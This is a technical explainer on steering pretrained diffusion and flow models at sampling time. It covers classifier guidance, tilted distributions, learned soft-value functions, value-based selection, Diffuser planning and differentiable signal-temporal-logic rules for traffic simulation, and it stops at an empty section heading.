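# Steering a Pretrained Generative Model at Sampling Time: Learned Value Functions and Written Guidance Rules

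## How a gradient steers a pretrained model while it samples

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, movements or robot actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Its samples resemble its training data, so a model trained on recorded traffic generates ordinary traffic. Users often want something more specific, such as a car that cuts in or a picture that fits a given outline. Steering at sampling time, which most papers call guidance, aims to produce such samples without retraining the pretrained network, or base model. At each denoising step, a program computes the gradient of a score with respect to the partly denoised sample, multiplies it by a number called the guidance strength, and adds the result to the step. The function that computes the score is called the guidance function.

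### From noise to a sample

Training begins with a clean example x_0 from the data and mixes Gaussian noise ε into it:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here t = 0 is the finished sample, t = 1 is pure noise, and anything between is a noisy state. Many papers instead count integer steps up to some T. The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the added noise ε, with squared error as the loss. To sample, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0, repeatedly applying the network and removing a little of the predicted noise, typically over 25 to a few hundred steps.

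Predicting noise is enough to generate data because the prediction can be converted into an estimate of the score, ∇ log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of all noisy states at time t. The score gives the direction in which noisy states become more probable fastest, and a sampler can use it at every noise level to turn noise back into data. Nobody can compute the score directly, because p_t averages over the whole data distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains the solution Pascal Vincent found in 2011. For one known clean example, the score of the noising step has a closed form, −ε/σ_t. A network trained by least squares to match this target over many random examples learns the target's average given x_t, which is the score of p_t. Dividing a noise prediction by −σ_t therefore gives an estimate of the score.

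The same quantity gives a guess at the finished sample. Tweedie's formula states that

x̂_0(x_t) = E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t² ∇ log p_t(x_t)) / α_t

Applying the network once thus turns any noisy state x_t into a clean estimate x̂_0, which is the mean of all the clean samples that could have produced x_t. When those samples fall into separate clusters, or modes, the mean can land between them. For example, averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a path through the obstacle.

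A flow model learns a velocity v(x_t, t) that carries noise to data along an ordinary differential equation, usually with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. Its clean estimate is x_t − t·v(x_t, t). This notation follows *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026), a method for guiding image generators and robot policies. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) explains that, under certain assumptions, the velocity, the noise and the score are interchangeable prediction targets, and the remaining difference between flow and diffusion models is the noise schedule.

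### Classifier guidance

Suppose the base model generates photographs of every kind and the user wants a corgi. Write y for the label. Bayes' rule gives p(x_t | y) ∝ p(x_t) p(y | x_t), and taking logarithms and gradients removes the normalising constant:

∇ log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p_t(y | x_t)

The base model already supplies the first term on the right. The second needs a classifier that takes a noisy picture and returns the probability of "corgi". Earlier work had shown that this works in principle, and Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) made it work at scale in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They trained classifiers on images with the same noise as the base model's inputs.

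Their derivation shows what the gradient does to a single step. The base model moves from x_t to a slightly cleaner state x by drawing from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Conditioning on the label multiplies that Gaussian by p(y | x), and the product is generally intractable to sample. But if the steps are small, Σ is small too, and log p(y | x) hardly bends over the region the Gaussian covers. A straight line will do: log p(y | x) ≈ (x − μ)·g + constant, with g the classifier's gradient at μ. Completing the square then gives

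−½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) + (x−μ)·g = −½(x−μ−Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ−Σg) + constant

which is the exponent of the same Gaussian with its mean moved by Σg. The guided sampler draws from

N(μ + sΣg, Σ)

where s is the guidance strength, and in practice Dhariwal and Nichol take g at the current noisy state. Deterministic samplers have no Σ to multiply by, so for them the gradient goes into the noise prediction, which becomes ε − σ_t g. That amounts to adding g to the score.

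Bayes' rule gives a guidance strength of s = 1, which was too weak in the first experiments. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like members of that class. Increasing s raised the probability to nearly 100% and improved the images. Since s·∇ log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^s, a larger s sharpens the classifier's distribution and pulls samples toward images that the classifier assigns to class y with the highest probability.

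The results on 256×256 ImageNet images show how much gradient steering helps. FID measures the distance between generated and real images in a recognition network's feature space, and lower is better. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

| Base model | Strength s | FID | Precision | Recall |
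|---|---|---|---|---|
| without class labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| with class labels | no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| with class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| with class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The score of 4.59 mattered at the time because it beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, a leading model of the type that had dominated image generation. The pattern in the other columns has stayed more relevant than that result. Past a point, stronger guidance increases fidelity but reduces diversity, and recall falls by half between the fourth row and the last.

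By Bayes' rule, a label-free model guided at s = 1 should sample from the same distribution as an unguided model that receives the label. In the table, however, their measured FIDs are 33.03 and 10.94, respectively. Some of that gap may come from the label-aware network being the better model, but it suggests that the classifier's gradient differed noticeably from the one the theory requires.

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised a different worry, that guidance might improve quality scores partly by fooling a classifier. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image until a classifier gives the desired answer, and image-quality measures such as FID also rely on a classifier. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance strength tenfold without producing adversarial examples. That answers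 the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't establish how much of a better score reflects a better picture.

### The distribution that steering aims at

A class label is a special case. More often there is a reward r(x), a number for each finished sample, and the user wants samples with more of it that still look like the base model's work. The usual formal target is the tilted distribution

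p_tilt(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where p is the base model's distribution, Z normalises, and λ ≥ 0 sets how much the reward counts. At λ = 0 the base distribution comes back unchanged. As λ grows, the mass gathers on the best-scoring samples that the base model can produce at all. Whatever had probability zero before still has probability zero, however high its reward.

The exponential form comes from an optimisation problem. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, use it as the common target for a whole family of sampling methods, because among all distributions q it maximises

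E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence, E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)], measures how far q has departed from the base model. The proof takes one substitution. Replacing log p with log p_tilt − λr + log Z turns the objective into

(1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_tilt)

The first term does not depend on q. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p_tilt, so the tilted distribution is optimal.

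Conditioning on a label is the case r(x) = log p(y | x) with λ = 1. At other strengths the match is only approximate, because raising a noisy classifier to a power differs from raising the clean classifier to that power and then averaging over the noise.

An example in one dimension has an exact answer. Let the base distribution be N(0, 1), let the reward be −(x − 2)², which peaks at 2, and let λ = 0.5. Multiplying the densities gives

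exp(−x²/2) · exp(−0.5(x − 2)²) ∝ exp(−(x − 1)²)

and this is N(1, 0.5), a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The samples move halfway to the reward's peak and bunch together. Unsteered samples earn an expected reward of −5. The tilted ones earn −1.5 and pay a penalty of 1.19 for departing from the base, for a total of −2.69. Going further does not help: a tight cluster around the peak, N(2, 0.1), earns −0.1 but pays 5.40. Its total of −5.50 is worse than not steering at all.

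To sample from p_tilt step by step, the sampler needs the score of its noisy versions. That score is the base model's score plus λ∇V_t(x_t), where V_t is the soft value, a kind of average of the reward still to come from x_t. In the example, under the flow schedule at t = 0.5, the base score at x_t = 0 is 0. The noisy version of the tilted distribution is N(0.5, 0.375), whose score at 0 is 0.5/0.375 = 4/3, so the exact guidance term is 4/3. Adding it moves the clean estimate from 0 to 2/3. In real problems V_t is unknown, so every practical method uses a substitute. The most common method replaces λV_t with λr at the clean estimate, which would give a guidance term of 2 here.

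With approximation, λ also no longer exactly determines the guidance strength, as it does in theory. Kim notes that in practice people tune the strength separately for each reward.

### Who supplies the function, and where the sampler evaluates it

Guidance involves two choices that people often conflate. The first is the source of the scoring function, which may be a network trained on data, or a formula or code that a person or a language model wrote. The second is where the sampler evaluates that function, which may be at the noisy state x_t or at the clean estimate x̂_0. All four combinations exist, but "learned" and "noise-aware" can sound like one property because classifier guidance, which came first, evaluates a learned function at the noisy state.

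A network evaluated at x_t must be trained on noisy inputs, because networks trained on clean pictures give no meaningful direction on noisy ones, as Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*. They cite a case in which researchers retrained CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, from scratch on noisy images. They instead applied off-the-shelf networks to the clean estimate. With Stable Diffusion as the base model, they steered pictures toward a given outline, a given face or given object positions, using public networks for segmentation, face recognition and object detection. The pictures followed the outlines well, with an average overlap of 0.898 between the requested and detected regions, and agreement with the text prompt held steady (0.249 against 0.247 without guidance). But steering toward a face lowered agreement with the prompt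 from 0.287 to 0.234, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that guidance leaves the underlying model's effectiveness intact.

A learned function can also stand in for a reward that has no usable gradient. In *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models*, Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026) fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, to a small number of scored samples. They guide sampling with its gradient at the clean estimate, score the new sample, and refit the Gaussian process. On one illustrated prompt, the preference score was 0.31 without guidance, 1.75 after eleven rounds, and 1.61 with the reward's true gradient.

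Written functions have been used longest in image restoration, where the damaged image y and the operation A that damaged it, such as a blur or a missing patch, are both known. The rule is to make A(x) match y. Lai and colleagues describe versions that apply this rule to the noisy sample x_t and versions that apply it to the clean estimate x̂_0. An early method by Yang Song and colleagues adds matching noise to y and compares it with A(x_t), which makes sense because A is linear. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) doesn't require A to be linear, because it penalises the squared difference between y and A(x̂_0).

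Because r is evaluated at the clean estimate x̂_0 but the sampler updates x_t, the chain rule gives the gradient as Dᵀ∇r(x̂_0), where D is the matrix of derivatives of the clean estimate with respect to the noisy state. Computing it requires backpropagating through the base model at every step. Some methods avoid this by shifting x̂_0 itself and continuing from the shifted estimate. Bansal and colleagues add such a correction when the ordinary gradient leaves the constraint poorly met, since raising the guidance strength tends to distort the image faster than the base model can repair it.

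If a learned function evaluated at the noisy state outperforms a written one evaluated at the clean estimate, the advantage may come from either the type of function or the point at which it is evaluated.

### Other ways to the same end, and the trouble with text

Fine-tuning on a reward changes the base model's weights and must be repeated for each new reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that this often moves the model toward the same tilted distribution. Classifier-free guidance uses no separate scoring function. One network, trained with the label sometimes left out, predicts the noise both with and without the label, and the sampler extrapolates from the unlabeled prediction past the labeled one. Best-of-n sampling draws n finished samples from the base model, scores them and keeps the one with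 the highest score. It requires no gradient but can only pick from what the base model produces.

Ho and Salimans' classifier-free method soon replaced classifier guidance in image generation, but it can strengthen only the kinds of condition the network saw in training. Gradient steering doesn't have this limit if the guidance function is differentiable. Many physics simulators that score candidate molecules are not differentiable, and for those Uehara and colleagues recommend methods that select among samples.

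Gradient steering also assumes that a sample can change by small amounts, because the straight-line approximation behind the guided step holds only for small moves in a continuous space. A pixel's brightness, a joint angle and the position of a car can all change this way. In text, however, no word lies one hundredth of the way from "left" to "right", so a small step from one toward the other does not produce a valid sentence. Most language models also generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so there is no rough draft of the whole text for a gradient to adjust.

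*Plug and Play Language Models* (Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of gradients to steer a language model. The method froze GPT-2 and changed its internal activations, which are continuous, unlike words. Before each new token, it moved the stored activations along the gradient of a small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a simple classifier, and GPT-2 then generated the token from the altered activations. A KL term kept the altered predictions close to the original ones, the same compromise between reward and departure from the original model that defines the tilted distribution.

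## What a learned value function predicts and how it is trained

Exact steering toward the tilted distribution requires the soft value of each noisy state. Nobody can compute this value directly, because it depends on every finished sample the noisy state could become. A learned value function is a network that takes only the noisy state and predicts the soft value or, in most of the methods below, an approximation of it.

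### Why the soft value gives the exact correction

For a reward r and a weight λ, the soft value is

V_t(x_t) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t]

The expectation is over the finished samples x_0 that the base model could produce from x_t. The exponential gives high-scoring samples more weight, and the logarithm and the factor 1/λ convert the result back to the reward's units.

To see why its gradient is the right correction, draw a finished sample from the tilted distribution and add noise to it as usual. The density of the noisy result is

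p_t^tilt(x_t) = ∫ p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) dx_0 / Z

By Bayes' rule, p(x_t | x_0) p(x_0) equals p_t(x_t) p(x_0 | x_t), so p_t(x_t) comes out of the integral and an expectation over x_0 remains:

p_t^tilt(x_t) = p_t(x_t) exp(λV_t(x_t)) / Z

Taking the logarithm and the gradient removes Z:

∇ log p_t^tilt(x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + λ∇V_t(x_t)

The base model supplies the first term, so guidance only has to add λ∇V_t. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this as a theorem in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and called the form previously unnoticed. Uehara and colleagues trace essentially the same result to older work in reinforcement learning and computational statistics, where the soft value is called a "twisting potential". Under the flow schedule, adding λ∇V_t to the score moves the clean estimate by λ∇V_t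 times t²/(1 − t). Kim uses this conversion, and the worked case below does too.

The soft value also obeys a recursion. If x_u is the next, slightly cleaner state after x_t, then

exp(λV_t(x_t)) = E[exp(λV_u(x_u)) | x_t]

At each step, the exact sampler multiplies the base model's distribution over x_u by exp(λV_u(x_u) − λV_t(x_t)). Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. This leaves exp(λr(x_0)) divided by a term that depends only on the starting noise. That term is nearly constant because pure noise carries almost no information about the finished sample, so the run produces samples from the tilted distribution. For small Gaussian steps, the linear approximation used in classifier guidance turns this reweighting into a shift of the mean by λΣ∇V_t.

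A simpler candidate would be the expected reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t]. A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose the base model passes through noisy states A and B equally often. Every sample that finishes from A scores 1, while half of those from B score 0 and half score 2.

| Noisy state | Expected reward | Soft value, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 1.86 |

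A and B have the same expected reward, whatever the value of λ. The tilted distribution gives more weight to samples that score 2, and only B leads to them. The exact sampler goes through B 61% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 5. The soft value is never below the expected reward, and for small λ the gap is about λ/2 times the variance of the reward. The two are interchangeable when the tilt is weak or the sample is nearly settled. They differ when one noisy state can still lead to very different rewards, which is also when the sampler's choices matter most. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves for mixtures of Gaussians that another common substitute for the soft value, the reward at the clean estimate, fails as a way to choose between modes.

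### Three things called "value"

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of time in its method, the time of the diffusion process and the time of the planning problem. Papers use "value" for predictions over either one, and sometimes for a score that involves neither.

The soft value and the expected reward both predict how a partly denoised sample will score once the sampler has finished it. The sampler only has to run the remaining denoising steps before the sample can be scored, without waiting for any event in the world.

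A critic predicts rewards over time in the world. *Adjoint Guidance Flow* (2026), a method for steering robot policies, defines Q(state, action) in the standard way, as the total reward expected from taking this action now and following the policy afterwards. It trains the critic by temporal-difference learning, which reduces the squared gap between the prediction for one recorded action and the sum of the reward that followed and the prediction for the next recorded action, usually discounted a little. The critic's inputs are always finished actions, because those are what a robot executes.

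A reward model scores a finished sample and does not predict how a partial one will turn out. For example, a network that rates how attractive a picture is needs the completed picture.

The base model, a reward model and a critic can score the same action differently. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle and the base model generates its steering for the next second, with −1 for left, 0 for straight on and +1 for right. Drivers in the data went left and right equally often and never straight on, which would hit the obstacle. A base model that fits this data gives left and right equal probability. The left lane is blocked further ahead, so cars that went left drove on for 2 seconds without a collision, while cars that went right drove on for 10. A reward model that checks only the next second for collisions gives 1 to left, 1 to right and 0 to straight on. A critic trained to predict the number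 of collision-free seconds gives 2 to left and 10 to right.

In this example, the noisy state is 0 halfway through sampling, at t = 0.5 under the flow schedule. A reward model applied to this state scores it as a decision to drive straight on and returns 0. The expected reward across denoising steps is 1, because the sampler can finish only at −1 or +1 and both score 1. It is also flat at this point, so it doesn't steer the car toward either side. The critic's output at 0 could be anything, because no car in its training data drove straight on.

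The sampler here needs a combination of two of them, the soft value across denoising steps with the critic as its reward. The probability of finishing on the right is 1/(1 + exp(−4x_t)), which has value one half and slope 1 at x_t = 0. For λ = 1, the soft value at 0 is 9.31 and its gradient is almost exactly 2. Multiplying this gradient by t²/(1 − t) = 0.5 moves the clean estimate from 0 to 1, a right turn. The expected critic score at the same point is 6, and its gradient of 8 would instead move the clean estimate to 4, far beyond any steering in the data. Cutting the guidance strength to a quarter would fix the overshoot at this point, but the correct factor changes with the noisy state and the noise level.

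*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, with three clusters of actions on a line. The critic is a formula, the negative squared distance to the best action. At all three guidance strengths tested, following the critic's gradient at the clean estimate led to the best action, but following it at the noisy action led to a worse one. This happened because the distance from a half-noised action to the best action is a different quantity from the distance that will remain when the action is finished. Such failures are usually explained by the critic not having been trained on noisy actions, but that can't explain this one, since a formula is equally valid everywhere.

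### Training on noised samples

The oldest method, used in classifier guidance, is to train a classifier on noised samples. With enough data and capacity, its output is p(y | x_t), the average of p(y | x_0) over the finished samples that x_t could become. The reward for conditioning on a label is log p(y | x_0) with λ = 1, and its exponential is p(y | x_0). The classifier's log-probability is therefore the soft value. The exponential average needs no separate calculation because the classifier already outputs probabilities.

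This convenient result does not hold for a numerical reward. The obvious method is to add noise to a sample and train the network to predict the clean sample's reward by minimising the squared error. The mean minimises squared error, so the network learns the expected reward, with the consequences seen in states A and B.

Diffuser, the planner that Janner and colleagues introduced, treats a plan as a two-dimensional array, with one column for each time step and rows for the states and actions. A diffusion model generates the whole array at once. A separate network, built like the first half of the diffusion model but with a single output, learns to predict a plan's total reward, or return. *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) describes this network's input as a noise-corrupted trajectory and its training target as the return of the original trajectory.

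To act, Diffuser observes the current state and fills the array with noise. At each denoising step, it applies the same shift as classifier guidance, but with the gradient of the predicted return instead of the classifier's gradient, and overwrites the first state with the observed one. After 20 denoising steps in the locomotion tasks, it executes the first action of the plan, observes the new state and plans again.

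Janner and colleagues tested their guided planner, Diffuser, on D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour for learning without further practice. Scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets about 100. Diffuser averaged 77.5 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 51.9 for imitating the data and 77.6 and 77.0 for two established reinforcement learning methods, CQL and IQL. With the return predictor guiding it, Diffuser thus did about as well as the ordinary methods of its day, even though its base model was trained without rewards.

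Diffuser achieved its more striking results without a value function. It averaged 119.5 in the Maze2D navigation tasks, compared with 47.0 for IQL. Janner and colleagues fixed the start and the goal in the array and let the model fill in the path between them, much as an image model fills in a missing patch. Those scores are evidence for the base model but don't test learned guidance.

### Learning the exact target by comparison

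Regression can estimate the soft value directly in two ways. One is to regress exp(λr(x_0)) instead of r(x_0) and take the logarithm afterwards. The other, soft Q-learning, uses the recursion and regresses each step's exponentiated value on the state before it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, generally advise against both. They found soft Q-learning less stable, and the exponentials become very large when λ is large. With rewards between 0 and 2 and λ = 5, the regression targets range from 1 to about 22,000, and a few high-reward samples dominate the loss.

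Contrastive energy prediction avoids absolute numbers. Cheng Lu and colleagues observed that guidance uses only the gradient of the soft value, so a network may be wrong by any constant. It is enough to learn how noisy samples compare with one another. Training goes as follows:

1. Take K clean samples and compute the weight exp(λr) of each.
2. Add noise to all of them, at the same noise level.
3. Have the network f give each noisy sample a number, and turn the K numbers into shares that sum to 1 with a softmax.
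4. Minimise the cross-entropy between the weights and the shares.

The network receives only noisy versions of the clean samples, so the average weight on a noisy sample is E[exp(λr(x_0)) | x_t], which equals exp(λV_t(x_t)). Cross-entropy is lowest when the shares are proportional to these average weights, which happens when f equals λV_t plus a constant. With unlimited data and capacity, the gradient is exact for any K above 1. In practice, Cheng Lu and colleagues divide the weights by their sum to keep training stable, which introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows.

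They also explain why the alternatives are inexact. Regression yields the expected reward, and diffusion posterior sampling yields the reward of the expected sample. Neither equals the soft value unless the noise is gone. Their paper reverses the inequality between the regression target and the true target, but the argument requires only that the two differ. In their two-dimensional examples, the exact target helped most at large λ, as the A and B example would suggest.

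Robot control required three networks: a diffusion model of the recorded actions, a critic that scores finished actions, and the comparison network, which extends the critic's scores to noisy actions. The comparison needs several actions for the same state, but a recording contains only one, so the diffusion model first generated K alternatives for every recorded state. The method averaged 86.6 on the D4RL locomotion tasks, against 75.3 for Diffuser in the paper's table. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, it averaged 78.3, against 74.2 for the best competitor, which chose among 32 candidate actions.

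The exact target cannot be credited with that whole difference, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Diffuser generates long plans and predicts their recorded returns, while the newer method generates one action and relies on a critic. The image experiments are a cleaner comparison because they changed only the loss. In them, contrastive training matched classifier guidance, with an FID of 4.74 against 4.59 when the base model received labels and 32.53 against 33.03 when it did not. This tie is expected in theory, because both losses have the soft value as their optimum. The gap noted earlier between the guided label-free model and the unguided model that receives the label also barely changed with the new loss, so the classifier's particular loss is probably not its cause.

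### Selecting with a value instead of following its gradient

A value function can steer sampling without a gradient. At each step of soft value-based decoding, the base model proposes M candidates for the next noisy state, the value function scores each, and the sampler picks one with probability proportional to exp(λV). This takes up to M times as much computation as ordinary sampling. Li and colleagues usually drew 20 candidates for images and 10 for molecules and genetic sequences. The value function can be any program that returns a number, so the method also works for discrete data such as DNA, where a gradient step isn't meaningful.

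The table compares two estimates of the value by median reward, where higher is better. The first is trained by running the base model many times, storing all the noisy states along the way, and regressing the final reward on them. The second is the reward at the clean estimate, which needs no training. The table also includes best-of-n sampling, which was allowed about the same computing time.

| Reward | Base model | Best-of-n | Gradient at clean estimate | Selection, trained value | Selection, clean estimate |
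|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image compressibility | −101.4 | −71.2 | −60.1 | −54.3 | −51.1 |
| Image aesthetics | 5.62 | 6.11 | 5.61 | 5.70 | 6.14 |
| Drug-likeness of a molecule | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.679 | 0.852 | 0.848 |
| Docking to the protein parp1 | 7.15 | 10.00 | 7.35 | 12.00 | 11.40 |
| Activity of a DNA enhancer | 0.121 | 1.807 | 3.782 | 5.074 | 5.353 |
| Ribosome load of an RNA | 0.406 | 0.912 | 0.426 | 1.042 | 1.214 |

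Training a value function helped with docking but made little difference for drug-likeness. For image aesthetics, the trained value function barely improved on the base model, while plain best-of-n came close to the top score. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to how well the value network learned in each domain. The gradient method's weak results on molecules are less informative than they look, because neither drug-likeness nor docking is differentiable, so the gradient has to come from a stand-in.

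Their default setting also departs from the theory. They always took the highest-scoring candidate, which corresponds to an infinite λ. In that limit, the soft value of a noisy state is the best reward still reachable from it, which is 2 for state B and 1 for state A. Both of their estimates would be closer to the average reward from each state, and would give B little advantage over A.

The methods differ a good deal in what they need and in what a change of reward costs:

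| Method | Training data | What the network learns | For a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on noised data | labelled samples | soft value of the label | collect labels, train a new classifier |
| Diffuser | recorded plans with rewards | expected return | recompute returns, retrain the predictor |
| Critic | recorded actions with rewards | expected return of a finished action | retrain the critic |
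| Contrastive energy prediction | scored samples, several per state | soft value, up to a constant | retrain; for control, the critic as well |
| Decoding, trained value | the base model's own runs, scored | expected reward | rescore the runs, retrain |
| Decoding, clean estimate | none | nothing | replace the reward |

The target in contrastive training includes λ, so exact steering with a different λ also requires training a new network.

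### What replaced these methods

In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models to find out which design choices matter. Their planner, Diffusion Veteran, generates a number of unguided plans, has a critic score the finished plans, and carries out the best one. It doesn't use gradients or need a network that can judge noisy plans. It averaged 83.2 on four AntMaze tasks, compared with 74.7 for contrastive energy prediction and 13.3 for Diffuser. On robot tasks in a simulated kitchen, it scored 83.8 to Diffuser's 54.1. Much of the gain over Diffuser came from other changes, such as a transformer network, plans that skip several moments at a time, and a separate model for turning planned states into actions. But Lu, Han and colleagues also varied one component at a time, and report that unguided sampling with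 selection can beat guidance.

Selection requires many candidates when actions have many dimensions, because good ones are then rare. Zhou and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for returning to gradients. They train an ordinary critic on finished actions and evaluate it at the clean estimate. Because they have recorded data but no policy to query during training, they use implicit Q-learning, which fits a state's value to the upper range of predicted returns for the actions recorded there. *QPILOTS* (2026) also takes the critic's gradient at the clean estimate, and reports an average success rate of 90% across 50 tasks on a benchmark that combines recorded data with further practice.

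In image generation, building a value network that takes noisy states as input now requires little compute. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) converts an existing reward model into one in about ten GPU-hours. It regresses the expected reward because the soft value made training less stable. Kim's VaLoP and the methods he compares it with also target the expected reward. The soft value, which is the exact target, has therefore mostly served as a reference point, and recent work that does estimate it tends to use search. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (Levy, Jain and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree of partly denoised crystals, finishes denoising along its branches, scores the results and passes the scores back up through the soft-value recursion. It trains no value network and needs no gradient from the reward.

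### Where the reward comes from

Almost every value function described so far was trained on a reward that a person had written down. The maze tasks give 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The locomotion tasks reward fast forward movement, and the block-stacking tasks give 1 for each successful placement. Compressibility and drug-likeness are short computations, and docking scores come from a physics program. Cheng Lu and colleagues even trained networks for a one-line reward, the average difference between an image's hue and a target hue, and needed a separate network each for red, green and blue.

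Some scores are themselves learned from data, including those from aesthetic and preference models for images and from the ribosome-load model, which was trained on laboratory measurements. For class labels, people supply examples of what they want. In control, though, "learned" guidance usually means a model trained to predict a hand-written score, so calling one method learned and another hand-written obscures how much they share.

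A learned value function can give a sampler a gradient where the reward has none. Let x_0 be how far a car drifts toward its neighbour, with base distribution N(0, 1), and let the reward be 1 if the drift exceeds 2, which counts as a collision, and 0 otherwise. This reward is flat on both sides of its jump, so it gives the sampler no direction. At t = 0.5 and x_t = 1, for example, the clean estimate is 1, where the reward and its gradient are both 0. But the final drift is distributed as N(1, 0.5), so the probability of a collision is 7.9%, and it rises by about 0.21 per unit of x_t. A network trained to predict the reward from noisy states learns that slope. A written rule that rewards closeness to the other car needs no training and has a slope everywhere, but writing it also means deciding how the collision should come about.

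The designer therefore often chooses between specifying an outcome and specifying how to reach it. If the designer specifies the outcome, the value function learns from the data what leads to it, provided the data contain enough cases in which it occurred. Training does not correct a flaw in the outcome's definition, so if the indicator counts a gentle touch and a head-on crash as the same outcome, the value function will also treat them alike.

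Janner and colleagues used both kinds of guidance to make Diffuser stack blocks in a requested order. A trained classifier evaluated the outcome, which was whether block A stood on block B. They added a written rule about the path, −Σ(c_i − 1)² over the opening steps of the plan, where c_i is 1 when the robot arm touches block A. With both, Diffuser scored 45.6 out of 100 on stacking in a given order and 58.9 on rearranging blocks, while the two comparison methods scored 0 on each task. They report results only for the two guidance functions combined, so the scores don't show how well the classifier would have worked without the written rule.

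## Guidance rules written by hand

Diffuser used a small hand-written rule to reward its robot arm for touching a block. For cars and pedestrians, such a rule takes a trajectory τ (the planned positions, speeds and headings over the next few seconds) and returns a differentiable loss J(τ), which is low when the trajectory does what the rule's writer wants. The sampler uses −J as the reward.

### Traffic rules as logic

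"No car ever exceeds 14 m/s" is either true or false, and a truth value has no slope to follow. Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, got around this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. STL gives each statement a number called its robustness, which is positive when the statement holds and negative when it fails, and grows with the margin. Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, had turned the definitions into differentiable code:

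| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| quantity > c | quantity − c |
| not A | −A |
| A and B | smaller of A and B |
| A or B | larger of A and B |
| A implies B | larger of −A and B |
| always A | minimum of A over time |
| eventually A | maximum of A over time |

The speed limit becomes the minimum over time of 14 − v_t. A plan with speeds of 12, 13.9, 14.2 and 13.8 m/s has margins of 2, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, so its robustness is −0.2. A plain minimum passes its whole gradient to the single worst moment, here the third, and leaves the others at zero. Leung and colleagues therefore also offer smooth versions, such as

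smin(a) = −(1/k) log Σ exp(−k a_i)

where each moment's share of the gradient is its term divided by the sum. At k = 10 the third moment gets 94% of the gradient and the score is −0.21. At k = 1 the shares are 4%, 29%, 40% and 27%, so the whole plan slows down, but the score drops to −1.13. According to *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020), the error for m values is at most log(m)/k and always on the low side, so a positive smooth minimum guarantees that the true one is positive. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the usual compromise, which is to start with a small k and raise it as the optimisation goes on.

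Another common smoothing averages the margins, weighted by the same shares, but it has no such guarantee. At k = 1 it gives the plan above a score of +0.09, even though the car breaks the limit. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns of this error. The logarithmic formula, however, overestimates a maximum, so an "eventually" rule can look satisfied when it isn't.

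A rule for a stop region takes more operators. Zhong and colleagues write it as "always, if the car is in the region, then eventually there is a stretch of m steps in which it is both in the region and stationary." This translates directly into a minimum over time for "always", a maximum for "if ... then", another maximum for "eventually", and minimums inside that. Read literally, the formula requires a car that has stopped and is pulling away to stop again, because it is still in the region. Unless the code records the first stop, it will hold the car there. The published measure, the lowest speed inside the region, could not detect this problem.

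### What CTG's experiments found

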